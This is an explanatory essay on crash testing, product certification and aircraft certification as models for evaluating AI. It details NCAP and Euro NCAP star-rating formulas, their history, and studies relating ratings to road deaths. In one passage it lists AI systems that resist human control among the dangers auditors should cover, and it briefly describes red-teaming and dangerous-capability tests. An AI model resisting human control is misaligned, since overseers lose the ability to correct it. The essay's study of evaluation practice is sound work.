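# Crash testing, product certification and aircraft certification as precedents for AI evaluation

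## What do crash ratings, product certification and aircraft certification each do?

Crash testing, product certification and aircraft certification check the safety of machines that ordinary people cannot check for themselves. A car buyer sees a star rating, and someone buying a kettle may find a safety mark on its base. An airline passenger sees no rating or mark, because a regulator approved the aircraft's design long before the flight. All three systems depend on testing infrastructure, meaning the shared laboratories, test methods, standards, staff and data that let products from many makers go through the same tests.

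People who want better testing of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite crash ratings, product certification and aircraft certification as examples to follow. The comparison tends to mix up four different jobs: rating products so that buyers can compare them, certifying that a product meets a written standard, approving a design before anyone may use it, and investigating failures.

### Four jobs

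The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has crashed new cars and published the results since the late 1970s. Its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) is meant to inform buyers. According to *Highway Safety* (1995), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the programme sets no minimum score, and NHTSA cannot punish a maker whose car does badly. But GAO noted that some people in the industry already regarded the test as a de facto regulation. Cars receive one to five stars, which according to NHTSA appear on the window stickers of new cars and in makers' advertising. NHTSA chose 37 models to test for the 2025 model year, and with older results for unchanged models, the ratings cover about 87 percent of the new fleet.

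The programme added its first pedestrian-protection results in September 2026, and 102 models from 10 makers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*. The web page for any other model may show a fail, a pending result or "not submitted", but none of these takes the car off the market.

Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers jointly support the European counterpart, Euro NCAP, which is not itself a government agency. About 90 percent of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. A sponsor, often the car's maker, pays for each test, and Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) limits the sponsor's influence. Euro NCAP chooses which version of the car to test, normally the best-selling one. Test cars must be picked at random from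 series production, and no brand may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. If a test car contains a prototype part, Euro NCAP repeats the test and takes that maker's next two models from dealers or the factory at least a month after customers first get theirs. Testing can start only once Euro NCAP has the car's legal approval papers, so a car with zero stars can still go on sale, as the British magazine Auto Express points out.

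Product certification gives a pass or fail result rather than a rating on a scale. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which dates from 1894, writes product safety standards. Makers pay it to test their products against those standards and can use the UL mark on the ones that pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts the number of products that carry the mark at 22 billion a year (one of the paper's many co-authors works for UL Solutions, the testing company). The paper says companies opt in because buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark, but that getting every company to take part has often required a legal mandate. The European CE mark relies more on the maker, who declares that the product complies, keeps the technical documents and accepts legal responsibility if it turns out to be unsafe. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the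 design and run tests.

Aircraft certification is mandatory. Before aircraft of a new design can enter normal service, the regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The maker runs most of the tests at its own expense. Under an arrangement called delegation, the FAA also lets some of the maker's employees make certification findings on the agency's behalf. Brundage and colleagues trace US aviation certification to a 1926 act, which industry leaders championed because they believed air travel would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

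Investigation starts from field data, meaning records of crashes, faults and complaints from products in use. In *NHTSA opens investigation into 1,033,632 Hondas* (2026), The Daily Car News reports that the agency began an inquiry into five Honda and Acura models after 701 owner complaints, or about one for every 1,500 vehicles. Complaints are a poor count of faults, since many owners never write in, but a programme that tests a single car of each model would almost certainly miss a problem anywhere near that rare. Crash tests also do not check for restart failures.

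| Job | Example | Who tests | Who pays | Can a bad result stop sales? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for buyers | NCAP, Euro NCAP | Independent laboratories | The US government; in Europe, a Euro NCAP member or the car's maker | No | Around launch or later |
| Certification against a standard | UL mark | UL | The maker | Sometimes by law; often because retailers and insurers want the mark | Before sale |
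| Approval before use | Aircraft type certificate | Mostly the maker, under the regulator's supervision | Mostly the maker | Yes | Before normal service |
| Investigation after failure | NHTSA defect inquiry | Government investigators | The government; the maker pays for recall repairs | Yes, if it ends in a recall or grounding | After complaints or accidents |

### Self-certification and type approval

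The United States and Europe have different systems for deciding whether a car is legal, and neither kind of NCAP makes that decision. Proposals for AI borrow from both systems.

In the United States, the maker declares that its own car meets the federal safety standards, which is called self-certification. NHTSA issues no approvals, stickers or certificates, according to *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office. The maker needs a reasonable basis for the declaration, but this can be engineering analysis or computer simulation, with no crash test, according to SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts. A notice in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, restated NHTSA's position that the official test procedures govern the agency's own checks. A maker does not have to design a car so that NHTSA can run those procedures on it.

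Each year since 1968, NHTSA has picked vehicles and equipment already on sale to test. It buys the cars from ordinary dealerships, so that it gets what a customer would get, and contract laboratories test them. If a car appears to fail, the maker may examine it, review the data and question the laboratory staff. A confirmed failure usually ends in a recall, and if the maker refuses, the case goes to the agency's lawyers and a public hearing. NHTSA tests only a small sample. GAO counted 145 tests under the frontal-crash standard between 1987 and 1992. NHTSA maintains that the programme gives makers a strong incentive to keep up their own quality control. This is plausible, given what a recall costs, but it is the agency's view of its own work.

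GAO's comparison of the legal test with the rating test shows that tests using the same equipment can serve different purposes. Both drove a car straight into a fixed barrier, with the same types of dummy in the front seats, and took the same measurements of head, chest and thigh. The legal test ran at 30 miles per hour with manual seat belts undone. The rating test ran at 35 with the belts fastened. The higher speed meant about 36 percent more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed ((35/30)² ≈ 1.36). Yet a model that NHTSA found to have failed at 30 could no longer be sold in the United States, while a terrible result at 35 harmed only the maker's reputation.

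Europe requires type approval, which means that a national authority must certify each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Specialist organisations known as technical services check the vehicle against the rules. For a long time they mainly tested prototypes before approval, according to the German car makers' association, the VDA. The EU then rewrote the law in a regulation that covers both approval and market surveillance, meaning checks on cars already on the market (European Parliament, 2018). Member states must now make regular spot checks on approved vehicles and publish the results. This brings Europe closer to the American practice of testing the cars customers buy, though Europe still requires approval before sale.

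### How developers and governments test AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many purposes its developer did not specify. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. AI evaluation is any structured test of what such a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

The most familiar kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks are the closest thing AI has to star ratings, because developers test their own models on them and customers, funders and regulators act on the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation a "shared measurement infrastructure" for this reason.

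Tests for dangerous capabilities measure something narrower, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK government's AI Security Institute before February 2025, describes the main methods. Automated question sets cover a wide range of topics at low cost. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a task with several steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model or get round its safeguards. They examine the model in more depth, but usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine, but these studies are too slow to run for every danger.

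The institute thought the science "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. That judgement is old for this field, but Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, were hardly more encouraging. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Contracts were confidential and differed from case to case, and companies might change a system soon after it was assessed. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested some models before release, which resembles the approval of an aircraft design except that the companies took part voluntarily. European law goes further. Dave and colleagues note that it requires developers of the general-purpose models with the most serious risks to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

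### The case for one investment

Older industries are appealing models for AI testing because they have accredited laboratories, agreed methods and decades of records. Brundage and colleagues conclude from food and product testing that AI companies should invest jointly in testing infrastructure, and from aviation that designs need several layers of checking. They do not offer these industries as gold standards, and they treat the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about leaving certification to the maker. Dave and colleagues look to clinical trials and civil aviation as models for independent evaluation, compulsory disclosure and the sharing of incident reports. They write that "the analogies are imperfect" because AI capability changes so quickly that an audit before release has a moving target, and because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an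 aircraft airworthy.

Much of this rests on a more ambitious claim, that one public investment in testing can serve both routine safety and the prevention of rare catastrophes. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover both, from buggy code and false medical information to biological weapons. If the claim holds, a government that pays for laboratories and staff to deal with everyday failures also gets some protection against disaster at little extra cost. Everyday failures alone justify spending money. More than 50,000 people died on American roads in 1980, according to GAO, most of them in crashes that are not widely remembered.

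In its strong form, the claim is that a test for everyday faults also exposes the disastrous fault. In its weak form, the test misses that fault, but the staff, equipment and records funded by the everyday work help someone else find it. GAO describes a modest example of the weak form, in which a poor result in the NCAP rating test typically led NHTSA to run the legal test on the same model. Consumer complaints also influenced which cars NHTSA chose. The AI Security Institute has tried something similar, running quick automated tests first and following up worrying results with slower, more expensive ones, up to full expert red-teaming. The institute says it is an open scientific question how far the quick tests can stand in for the slow ones. The answer matters because nobody orders the slow test if the quick one misses the danger.

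### Three meanings of "catastrophic"

A rare catastrophic failure is one that happens too infrequently to appear in ordinary testing and causes very large harm, either in a single event or in total across many. "Catastrophic" means different things in different industries, and evidence about one kind of catastrophic failure may be of little use in understanding another.

A failure in aviation usually kills many people in a single event. The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Such a crash is impossible to overlook, and it leaves wreckage and flight records for investigators.

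A car defect can kill about as many people as a plane crash without anyone noticing the pattern. If an airbag inflator bursts in a small share of crashes, the deaths happen in different places, months apart, and each looks like the result of an ordinary road accident. Finding the defect depends on someone collecting the reports and recognizing that they are connected.

People fear that AI could harm a whole society. The dangers that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that resist human control. For the worst of these, there is no record of past cases to check a test against. The older industries had such records, but only because people had died. The United States made approval of new medicines compulsory only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it tightened aviation standards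 after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI can reach a comparable level of safety without a disaster forcing the change, which few of the industries they studied managed to do.

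## How does a crash test become a star rating?

The US star rating was originally based on crashing one car, with two dummies inside, into a barrier. NHTSA published the first star ratings in December 1993, for 1994 models. The original calculation is the easiest version to follow from impact to rating because GAO set out every step.

### What the dummy records

In the frontal rating test, the car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with a belted dummy in each front seat. Each dummy is built like an average man, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 165 pounds.

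The legal test of the time ran at 30 miles per hour. A 1,500-kilogram car hits the barrier with about 135 kilojoules of energy at that speed and about 184 at 35 miles per hour, but the bonnet that absorbs it is the same length.

The barrier does not move, so the car absorbs nearly all of its own energy. A heavy car's weight gives it no advantage in this test, though it would in a collision with a lighter car. For this reason, NHTSA warned buyers to compare only cars within 500 pounds of each other.

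The main measure for the head is the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how hard the head decelerates with how long this lasts:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in g, or multiples of gravity, and time is in seconds. Analysts use the stretch of the crash, up to 36 milliseconds long, that gives the highest score. An average of 60 g over 36 milliseconds gives a score of about 1,000, which was the legal limit. NHTSA associated that score with a one-in-six chance of a serious skull injury. Because of the power of 2.5, doubling the average acceleration over the same interval raises the score more than fivefold.

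For the chest, the laboratory recorded the peak acceleration sustained over 3 milliseconds. The legal limit was 60 g, a level associated with four or more broken ribs. The laboratory also measured the load on the thighs, but this did not count towards the stars, so in principle a car could get five stars even if the load was high enough to break the driver's legs.

### From injury scores to stars

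NHTSA used to publish the raw scores, and critics complained that they left buyers confused. After a Senate committee pressed for something clearer, the agency converted the scores into probabilities of serious injury:

P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest acceleration in g))

P(combined) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

The head and chest formulas are S-shaped curves, so the estimated risk rises slowly at low scores and then steeply. The combined probability is the chance of at least one of the two injuries, assuming they are independent. That assumption simplifies the calculation, but a crash that is hard on the head is often hard on the chest too. The combined probability then determined the number of stars.

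| Stars | Combined probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 10% |
| 4 | over 10%, up to 20% |
| 3 | over 20%, up to 35% |
| 2 | over 35%, up to 45% |
| 1 | over 45% |

For a car with a HIC of 500 and a chest reading of 45 g, the formulas give a head risk of 3.7 percent, a chest risk of 8.1 percent and a combined risk of 11.5 percent, so the car gets four stars. If the chest reading falls to 40 g, the combined risk falls to 9.3 percent and the car gets five. A car exactly at both legal limits would have a combined risk of 34 percent and barely get three stars. Three stars could therefore mean a one-in-three chance of serious injury, though a buyer might read them as a respectable average.

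The frontal test is now only part of the rating. NHTSA added a side test with a moving barrier in 1996, rollover assessments in 2000 and 2003, and a side test with a pole in 2011, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). The front, side and rollover ratings now combine into one overall rating, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. Driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking do not affect the stars. NHTSA instead shows a checkmark for each system that meets its criteria, and a carmaker can earn the checkmark by declaring that its system passes.

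### Publicity in place of law

Car executives used to say that safety did not sell. According to Aaron Gordon's *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* (2021), a Ford vice president told this to Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA employee, in 1980. Gillis ran focus groups to check and found that buyers did ignore safety when they chose a car, because they mistakenly thought that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe.

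Joan Claybrook, who then ran NHTSA, was receiving about 200,000 letters a year from people who wanted safety information. Making the legal test harder would have required a long rule-making process or a new law, but her agency was free to crash cars at 35 miles per hour and publish the results, with photographs of the wrecks and the mangled dummies.

Gillis turned the results into the *Car Book*, which gave each tested car a pass or a fail. NHTSA rushed it out before a possible change of president in January 1981. Most of the cars failed, and hundreds of thousands of people asked for a copy. Ronald Reagan's appointee at NHTSA then cancelled the book, although the crash tests continued. The results were still public documents, and Gillis collected them, left the agency and published the book privately. The cancellation exposed a weakness in crash testing, which puts little pressure on car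 makers if buyers never hear the results.

Gordon writes that when buyers did hear about the results, they moved towards better-scoring cars of the same class, and makers began designing for crashes at 35 miles per hour. GAO's figures are consistent with this account. The average risk of serious injury in the frontal test fell from over 50 percent in 1980 to under 20 percent in 1993, equivalent to a move from one star to at least four on the later scale. Publicity does not explain all of the improvement, because much of it came from airbags, and the government phased in a legal requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars between 1987 and 1990. These figures also do not show whether better scores meant fewer deaths on the road.

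### The Rover 100 and the Volvo S40

European law was weaker at first. From the 1970s, EU rules limited how far the steering wheel could move back when a car hit a solid wall at 50 kilometres per hour, according to David Ward's *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*. The test did not use dummies to measure injuries, and there was no side test. Government-backed researchers pointed out that colliding cars usually overlap only partly, so one side of the structure takes the load and the passenger compartment may collapse. They crashed three popular models in 32 tests and developed the offset deformable barrier. Only 40 percent of the car's front hits it, and its honeycomb face crumples like the front of another car.

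Car makers lobbied for an easier test, and the European Commission proposed one in 1994. The European Parliament voted unanimously in 1996 to restore the researchers' version, which became law for new models in October 1998. This account comes from Ward, who created Euro NCAP and was on the winning side, but he quotes the Commission's admission that no experiment supported the lower barrier height it had proposed for the side test.

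Euro NCAP used the same frontal barrier before the law required it, and ran the test at 64 kilometres per hour rather than the 56 that the researchers had proposed as a starting point. As in the United States, a small increase in speed made the rating test much harder. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car tested at 64 has 31 percent more energy than one tested at 56 ((64/56)² ≈ 1.31).

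The first results came out on 4 February 1997 and rated seven small cars out of a maximum of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, four other models got two, and the top-selling Rover 100 got one. Leading makers said the tests were so severe that four stars were "impossible", according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017). Five months later the Volvo S40 got four. This showed that four stars were possible and made a two-star rating harder for rival makers to defend. But it is poor evidence that publicity had already changed anyone's engineering, because five months is too short to design a car.

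Car makers dropped their objections and began to sponsor tests of their own cars, according to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016). Van Ratingen heads Euro NCAP. The Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars in 2001, after Euro NCAP added an optional pole test that rewarded airbags protecting the head.

Protection for pedestrians improved much more slowly. Euro NCAP had rated it since 1997, but no car got four stars for it until the Citroën C6 in 2005. Van Ratingen and colleagues blame an industry unwilling to invest. I suspect buyers also played a part, because a softer bonnet protects pedestrians rather than the person paying for it. Such designs stayed uncommon until 2009, when Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of its overall rating and the EU adopted a new regulation on it. Because both changes came in the same year,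 it is hard to tell how much publicity alone would have achieved.

### Who decides what counts as five stars?

In the United States a federal agency, NHTSA, decides how cars are rated. It has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them before it changes the ratings. This takes years, and a new administration can let the work lapse. The programme is also small, with eight full-time staff and a budget that Gordon puts at about $10 million a year in Barack Obama's second term and $8 million in 2020.

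Euro NCAP is a non-profit association. Its 12 members in 2016 included six national governments, the regional government of Catalonia, motoring clubs, a consumer body and Thatcham, a British research centre for motor insurers. Car makers and their suppliers cannot join, but Euro NCAP works closely with them. Van Ratingen told Gordon that it is almost impossible to write a test for new technology without knowing the technology thoroughly. Some safety campaigners distrust this closeness because the industry has often resisted tougher rules. The American process is slower, but it forces NHTSA to answer the industry's objections in print.

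A third arrangement is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund and that runs its own crash tests. Insurers pay for the damage when cars crash, so they have their own reasons to want safer cars, and they do not need a government's permission to publish a rating. Ward notes that IIHS was already using the offset barrier at 64 kilometres per hour in 1995, while the European Commission was still calling for more research. IIHS later added a small overlap test, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Its most recent ratings cover commercial vehicles and are the subject of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New IIHS Crash Ratings for Cargo Vans and Work Pickups* (2026).

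### When nearly every car scores well

Ratings help buyers only if cars get different ones. NHTSA's website listed 353 crash-tested cars for the 2020 model year, and Gordon found that 73 percent had five stars. The rest had four, except for the Ford Transit van. Two of these cars picked at random would have the same number of stars about 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if cars were spread evenly across the five grades. Five-star cars can also differ in risk. Under the 1994 formulas, cars with a 2 percent and a 9 percent risk of serious injury both got five stars.

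Top scores were at least as common in Europe. Ward reported in 2018 that 79 percent of cars sold in the EU had five stars (this counts sales, while Gordon's figure counts models). A large share of top scores may just mean that cars have become good at what the programme tests, so it does not prove that the programme has failed. It is more useful to ask whether a car that got five stars ten years ago would still get them.

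In the United States, a higher standard probably would have revealed differences between cars. Claybrook told Gordon that cars still differed in safety, but that the standard was too low to show it. Gordon suggests grading on a curve, so that some cars always finish in the bottom 10 percent. This would restore the ranking at no cost, but buyers could no longer tell whether cars in general were getting safer, and a maker could lose a star because its rivals had improved. NHTSA also usually crashes only one car of each model, so under a curve, models could get different grades because of chance differences in their test results.

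When too many cars earn top ratings, Euro NCAP makes the test harder. Van Ratingen and colleagues write that by 2007 so many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the media were losing interest, and that the ratings did not count technology that prevents crashes. In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single one. Each car earned a percentage of the available points for protecting adults, children and pedestrians and for its safety technology, and the overall score was a weighted sum of the four. A car also had to reach a minimum in each area, so excellent airbags could not make up for a bonnet that was dangerous to pedestrians.

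The protocols for 2026 are the largest revision since then, according to Euro NCAP (2025). They score each of four stages out of 100: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Each star rating requires a minimum score in every stage. Electric door handles must still work after an impact, and cars gain credit for physical buttons, which may distract drivers less than a touchscreen. Testers also drive the cars on ordinary roads to check whether the assistance systems are annoying, since drivers may switch off a system that keeps beeping at them. Euro NCAP will now revise the protocols every three years, so makers know when the tests will next get harder.

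### Why the American updates came late

NHTSA last made a major upgrade to its ratings for 2011 models. In December 2015 it proposed another, to take effect in 2018, but never carried it out. Florida Bulldog (2019) reported that the Auto Alliance, a carmakers' trade group, supported dropping the plan because the updates "lacked valid test procedures" and adequate proof of benefits. But Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, said in NTSB's *Automobile Safety Rating System Is Failing Consumers* (2022) that the ratings were approaching "near irrelevance" because they left out technology that prevents crashes.

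In late 2024 NHTSA adopted a pedestrian-protection test and checkmarks for four more driver-assistance systems, all due to start with 2026 models. The carmakers' current trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked in April 2025 for a delay of at least a year. It complained that NHTSA had not published the pedestrian test procedures, that technical questions remained open, and that carmakers had too little time to redesign cars and buy test equipment. It also objected that pass-or-fail results would show buyers too little about how cars differed.

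In September 2025 NHTSA agreed to wait until the 2027 model year. It accepted that makers could not sensibly pay for tests whose procedures might change, and it wanted time to try the procedures itself. But it rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass from the start, because the programme exists to reward cars that do better than the law requires.

The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the existing rating "a mere participation trophy" and said that "safety delayed is safety denied". But automakers had a good case for delaying the pedestrian test, because NHTSA released the procedures only with the postponement, some ten months after adopting the test. They had a weaker case for delaying the driver-assistance checkmarks, because those procedures already existed. NHTSA in effect conceded this by letting 2026 models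 earn the new checkmarks early.

NHTSA defends pass-or-fail checkmarks by citing how quickly technologies spread after it began recommending them. The share of vehicles with a forward-collision warning that met NHTSA's criteria rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. For one form of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of 2023 models. But these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the checkmarks rather than from cheaper sensors or competition that would have happened anyway.

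A high pass rate also depends on how hard the test is. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying a separate legal requirement for more capable automatic braking from 2029 to 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd because the department was also speeding up the arrival of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

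In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping two old tests from the ratings programme. One is the fishhook, a rollover manoeuvre, and the agency would rely instead on a similar test that the law already requires. The other checks whether side airbags could hurt someone sitting out of position. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a summary by the testing company, NHTSA believes that both tests have achieved their original goals. But PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary from a service that tracks regulation, gives a different reason for dropping the airbag test: its results were hard to reproduce and had shown no correlation with real injuries. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the test had achieved its goal.

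The same proposal would delay a rating for crash-avoidance technology by one year and the updated crash and overall ratings by two. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* had tentatively planned to add more advanced dummies, a small female dummy in the driver's seat and an angled frontal crash test by 2028. Driver monitoring for drowsiness would now be added starting with 2036 models.

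NHTSA went ahead with the postponed pedestrian test and published the first results on 18 September 2026. European buyers had been able to look up a car's pedestrian score since 1997. Laboratories fire child-sized and adult-sized dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen area, a dummy upper leg at the bonnet's front edge, and a whole dummy leg at the bumper. Morrison expects the recognition to encourage safer designs in more models.

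## Do better crash ratings mean fewer deaths on the road?

Drivers of cars with good crash scores are less likely to die in a collision, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the scores. In the early American data, it came mostly from the cars with the worst scores. Researchers took a long time to establish this. One early comparison of NCAP results with national death records found no substantial relationship, even after the data were narrowed by belt use, direction of impact and car size. Congress then required NHTSA, in the spending law for 1992, to check whether its tests predicted injuries and deaths on the road.

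### Two cars in the same crash

*Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) compared crash-test results with road deaths for NHTSA and explained why earlier attempts had failed. The tests used belted dummies, but until the mid-1980s too few Americans wore seat belts to provide enough deaths among belted occupants for comparison. Death rates also depend heavily on who drives a car. The Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, but it is very unlikely that the Corvette's structure was nine times as dangerous. Even after adjusting for drivers' age and sex and the size of the car, the Chevrolet Nova's death rate was 36 percent higher than that of the Toyota Corolla, which was essentially the same car.

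Kahane therefore looked only at head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. A reckless driver is more likely to get into such a collision, but recklessness has little effect on who survives it. Survival depends mainly on the weights of the cars, the drivers' age and sex, and how well each car protects its driver. Kahane found 396 collisions in which both cars matched models that NHTSA had tested.

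A formula fitted to the crash records gave each driver's expected risk of death:

Risk for driver 1 = e^z / (1 + e^z)

z = 0.616 − 5.427 × (ln W₁ − ln W₂) + 0.0531 × (A₁ − A₂) + 0.34 × (F₁ − F₂)

W is the car's weight, A is the driver's age, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the cars and drivers are identical, each driver's risk of death is 65 percent. The risk is above half because every collision in the sample killed at least one driver and some killed both. If one car is 1 percent heavier than the other, its driver's odds of death are about 5 percent lower, so small errors in weight could have distorted the results. Kahane therefore checked the manufacturers' weights against cars that NHTSA had weighed in its legal compliance tests.

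In 125 of the collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g at the dummy's chest in the NCAP test and the other 56 g or less.

| Chest reading in the NCAP test | Drivers who died | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Over 56 g | 80 | 68.2 |
| 56 g or less | 74 | 77.6 |

Kahane compared the actual deaths with the expected ones:

1 − [(74/80) / (77.6/68.2)] = 19 percent

Drivers of the cars with lower chest readings had a 19 percent lower risk of death after adjustment for weight, age and sex. Without the adjustment, the difference was 7.5 percent (74 deaths against 80), so more than half of the result comes from the adjustment.

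The same method gave a 14 percent lower risk for cars with good head scores and a 20 percent lower risk for those with low thigh loads. When Kahane combined all three measurements, drivers of cars with good scores had a 20 to 25 percent lower risk than drivers of equally heavy cars with poor ones. These figures probably overstate the difference a little, because Kahane chose the 56 g boundary that gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size, and fitted the weights in the combined score to the same crashes. But many other boundaries also gave significant results, and adding up the injury probabilities worked almost as well.

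The thigh result is odd because leg injuries rarely kill people. Kahane could not fully explain it, but noted that well-designed cars tend to score well on everything. The thigh load, which NHTSA left out of the star formula, may have predicted deaths because a low load was a sign of careful engineering.

Few of the 396 collisions closely resembled the laboratory test, because the cars met at various speeds and angles, often with only part of their fronts overlapping. The scores still predicted deaths, which suggests that they measured something more general than how a car performs when it hits a flat wall. The study did not cover collisions with trees or trucks, side impacts, rollovers, or drivers without seat belts.

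### Only the worst fifth stood out

GAO studied the same question in 1995 using deaths per registered car. It matched test results to 1,036 deaths of drivers who had a belt or airbag, among about 19 million registered cars, and sorted the models into fifths by test results. The death rates below are scaled so that the best-scoring fifth equals 100.

| Group of models | Average risk of serious injury in the test | Death rate on the road |
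|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 9% | 100 |
| Second | 14% | 115 |
| Third | 19% | 114 |
| Fourth | 31% | 99 |
| Worst fifth | 72% | 128 |

Only the worst fifth had a death rate significantly different from the others. Its predicted risk of serious injury was about eight times that of the best fifth, but its death rate was only 28 percent higher. On the 1994 scale, the average risks of the five groups, from best to worst, would earn five, four, four, three and one stars. The three-star group had the lowest death rate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

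GAO adjusted only for model year and body style, so differences between drivers could have hidden real differences between cars, a problem Kahane had tried to avoid. But Kahane's better method also showed no significant difference between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones. On this evidence, a buyer in the mid-1990s had good reason to avoid the worst cars but little reason to pay extra for a five-star rating over a four-star one.

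### Would the same car get the same stars again?

Part of the trouble may have been chance, since NHTSA usually tested only one car of each model. The agency had only once checked how much results varied, in a study published in 1984. Three laboratories each crashed four Chevrolet Citations from a run of 12 built consecutively. The head injury scores ranged from 495 to 954 and averaged 685. GAO calculated from this spread that two scores had to differ by about 219 points before anyone could be confident the difference was real. When Volvo crashed seven of its own 760s, the scores ranged from 697 to 1,004.

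GAO also obtained results from carmakers' own crash tests on 119 models from 1991 to 1994, which used essentially the same procedure as NCAP. The carmaker's test and NHTSA's gave the same number of stars for the driver in 55 percent of cases and for the front passenger in 45 percent. In 8 percent they differed by two stars or more, and three cars that earned one star for the driver in NHTSA's test had earned four in the carmaker's. The carmakers had volunteered these results, and GAO did not know whether they had run other tests with different results.

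Star ratings can also make a trivial difference look important. A car with a chest reading of 40 g and a head injury score of 550 got five stars, while one with the same chest reading and a head injury score of 555 got four.

This unreliability makes it harder to judge whether the ratings predict deaths. If chance puts some three-star cars in the four-star group and some four-star cars in the three-star group, the two groups' death rates will look more alike than they should. The small differences in the middle of GAO's table may therefore partly reflect too few tests per model. NHTSA changed its procedures after the Citation tests, but by 1995 it had not repeated those tests to see whether the changes had helped.

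### Euro NCAP stars and Swedish crashes

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, applied a method known as paired comparison to Swedish police reports. Like Kahane's study, it compares two drivers in the same crash, but it covers all kinds of collision between two cars, and injuries as well as deaths. For each group of cars, such as those with three stars, the researchers counted three types of crash:

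- x₁, in which both drivers were hurt
- x₂, in which only the driver of the three-star car was hurt
- x₃, in which only the other driver was hurt

Relative risk = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

The other cars represent traffic as a whole, so researchers can compare results between groups. For fatal and severe injuries, three-star cars had a relative risk of (68 + 59) / (68 + 140) = 0.61, and two-star cars had a relative risk of (55 + 80) / (55 + 91) = 0.92.

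Part of that gap arose because the three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier. After adjusting for weight, the risk relative to unrated cars was 0.89 for two-star cars, 0.75 for three-star cars and 0.70 for four-star cars. Lie and Tingvall's main finding is that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. That fits the comparison of four-star cars with unrated ones, but compared with two-star cars, the weight-adjusted reductions are only 16 percent for three-star cars and 21 percent for four-star cars. The sample was also small, with only 31 drivers of four-star cars killed or severely injured. Only 20 drivers of rated cars of any kind died, so the study provides little evidence about deaths alone.

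Later Swedish studies covered more crashes. One used police data and insurance records, including the injury ratings that the insurer Folksam calculates from real crashes. It found that five-star cars had a 23 ± 8 percent lower risk of fatal and serious injury than two-star cars, and a 68 ± 32 percent lower risk of death. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes and put the reductions at 22 ± 4 percent for fatal and serious injury and 40 ± 16 percent for death. The two estimates for fatal and serious injury are almost identical. Deaths are much rarer, so the estimates for death are far apart, though their margins overlap.

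### Severe and minor injuries

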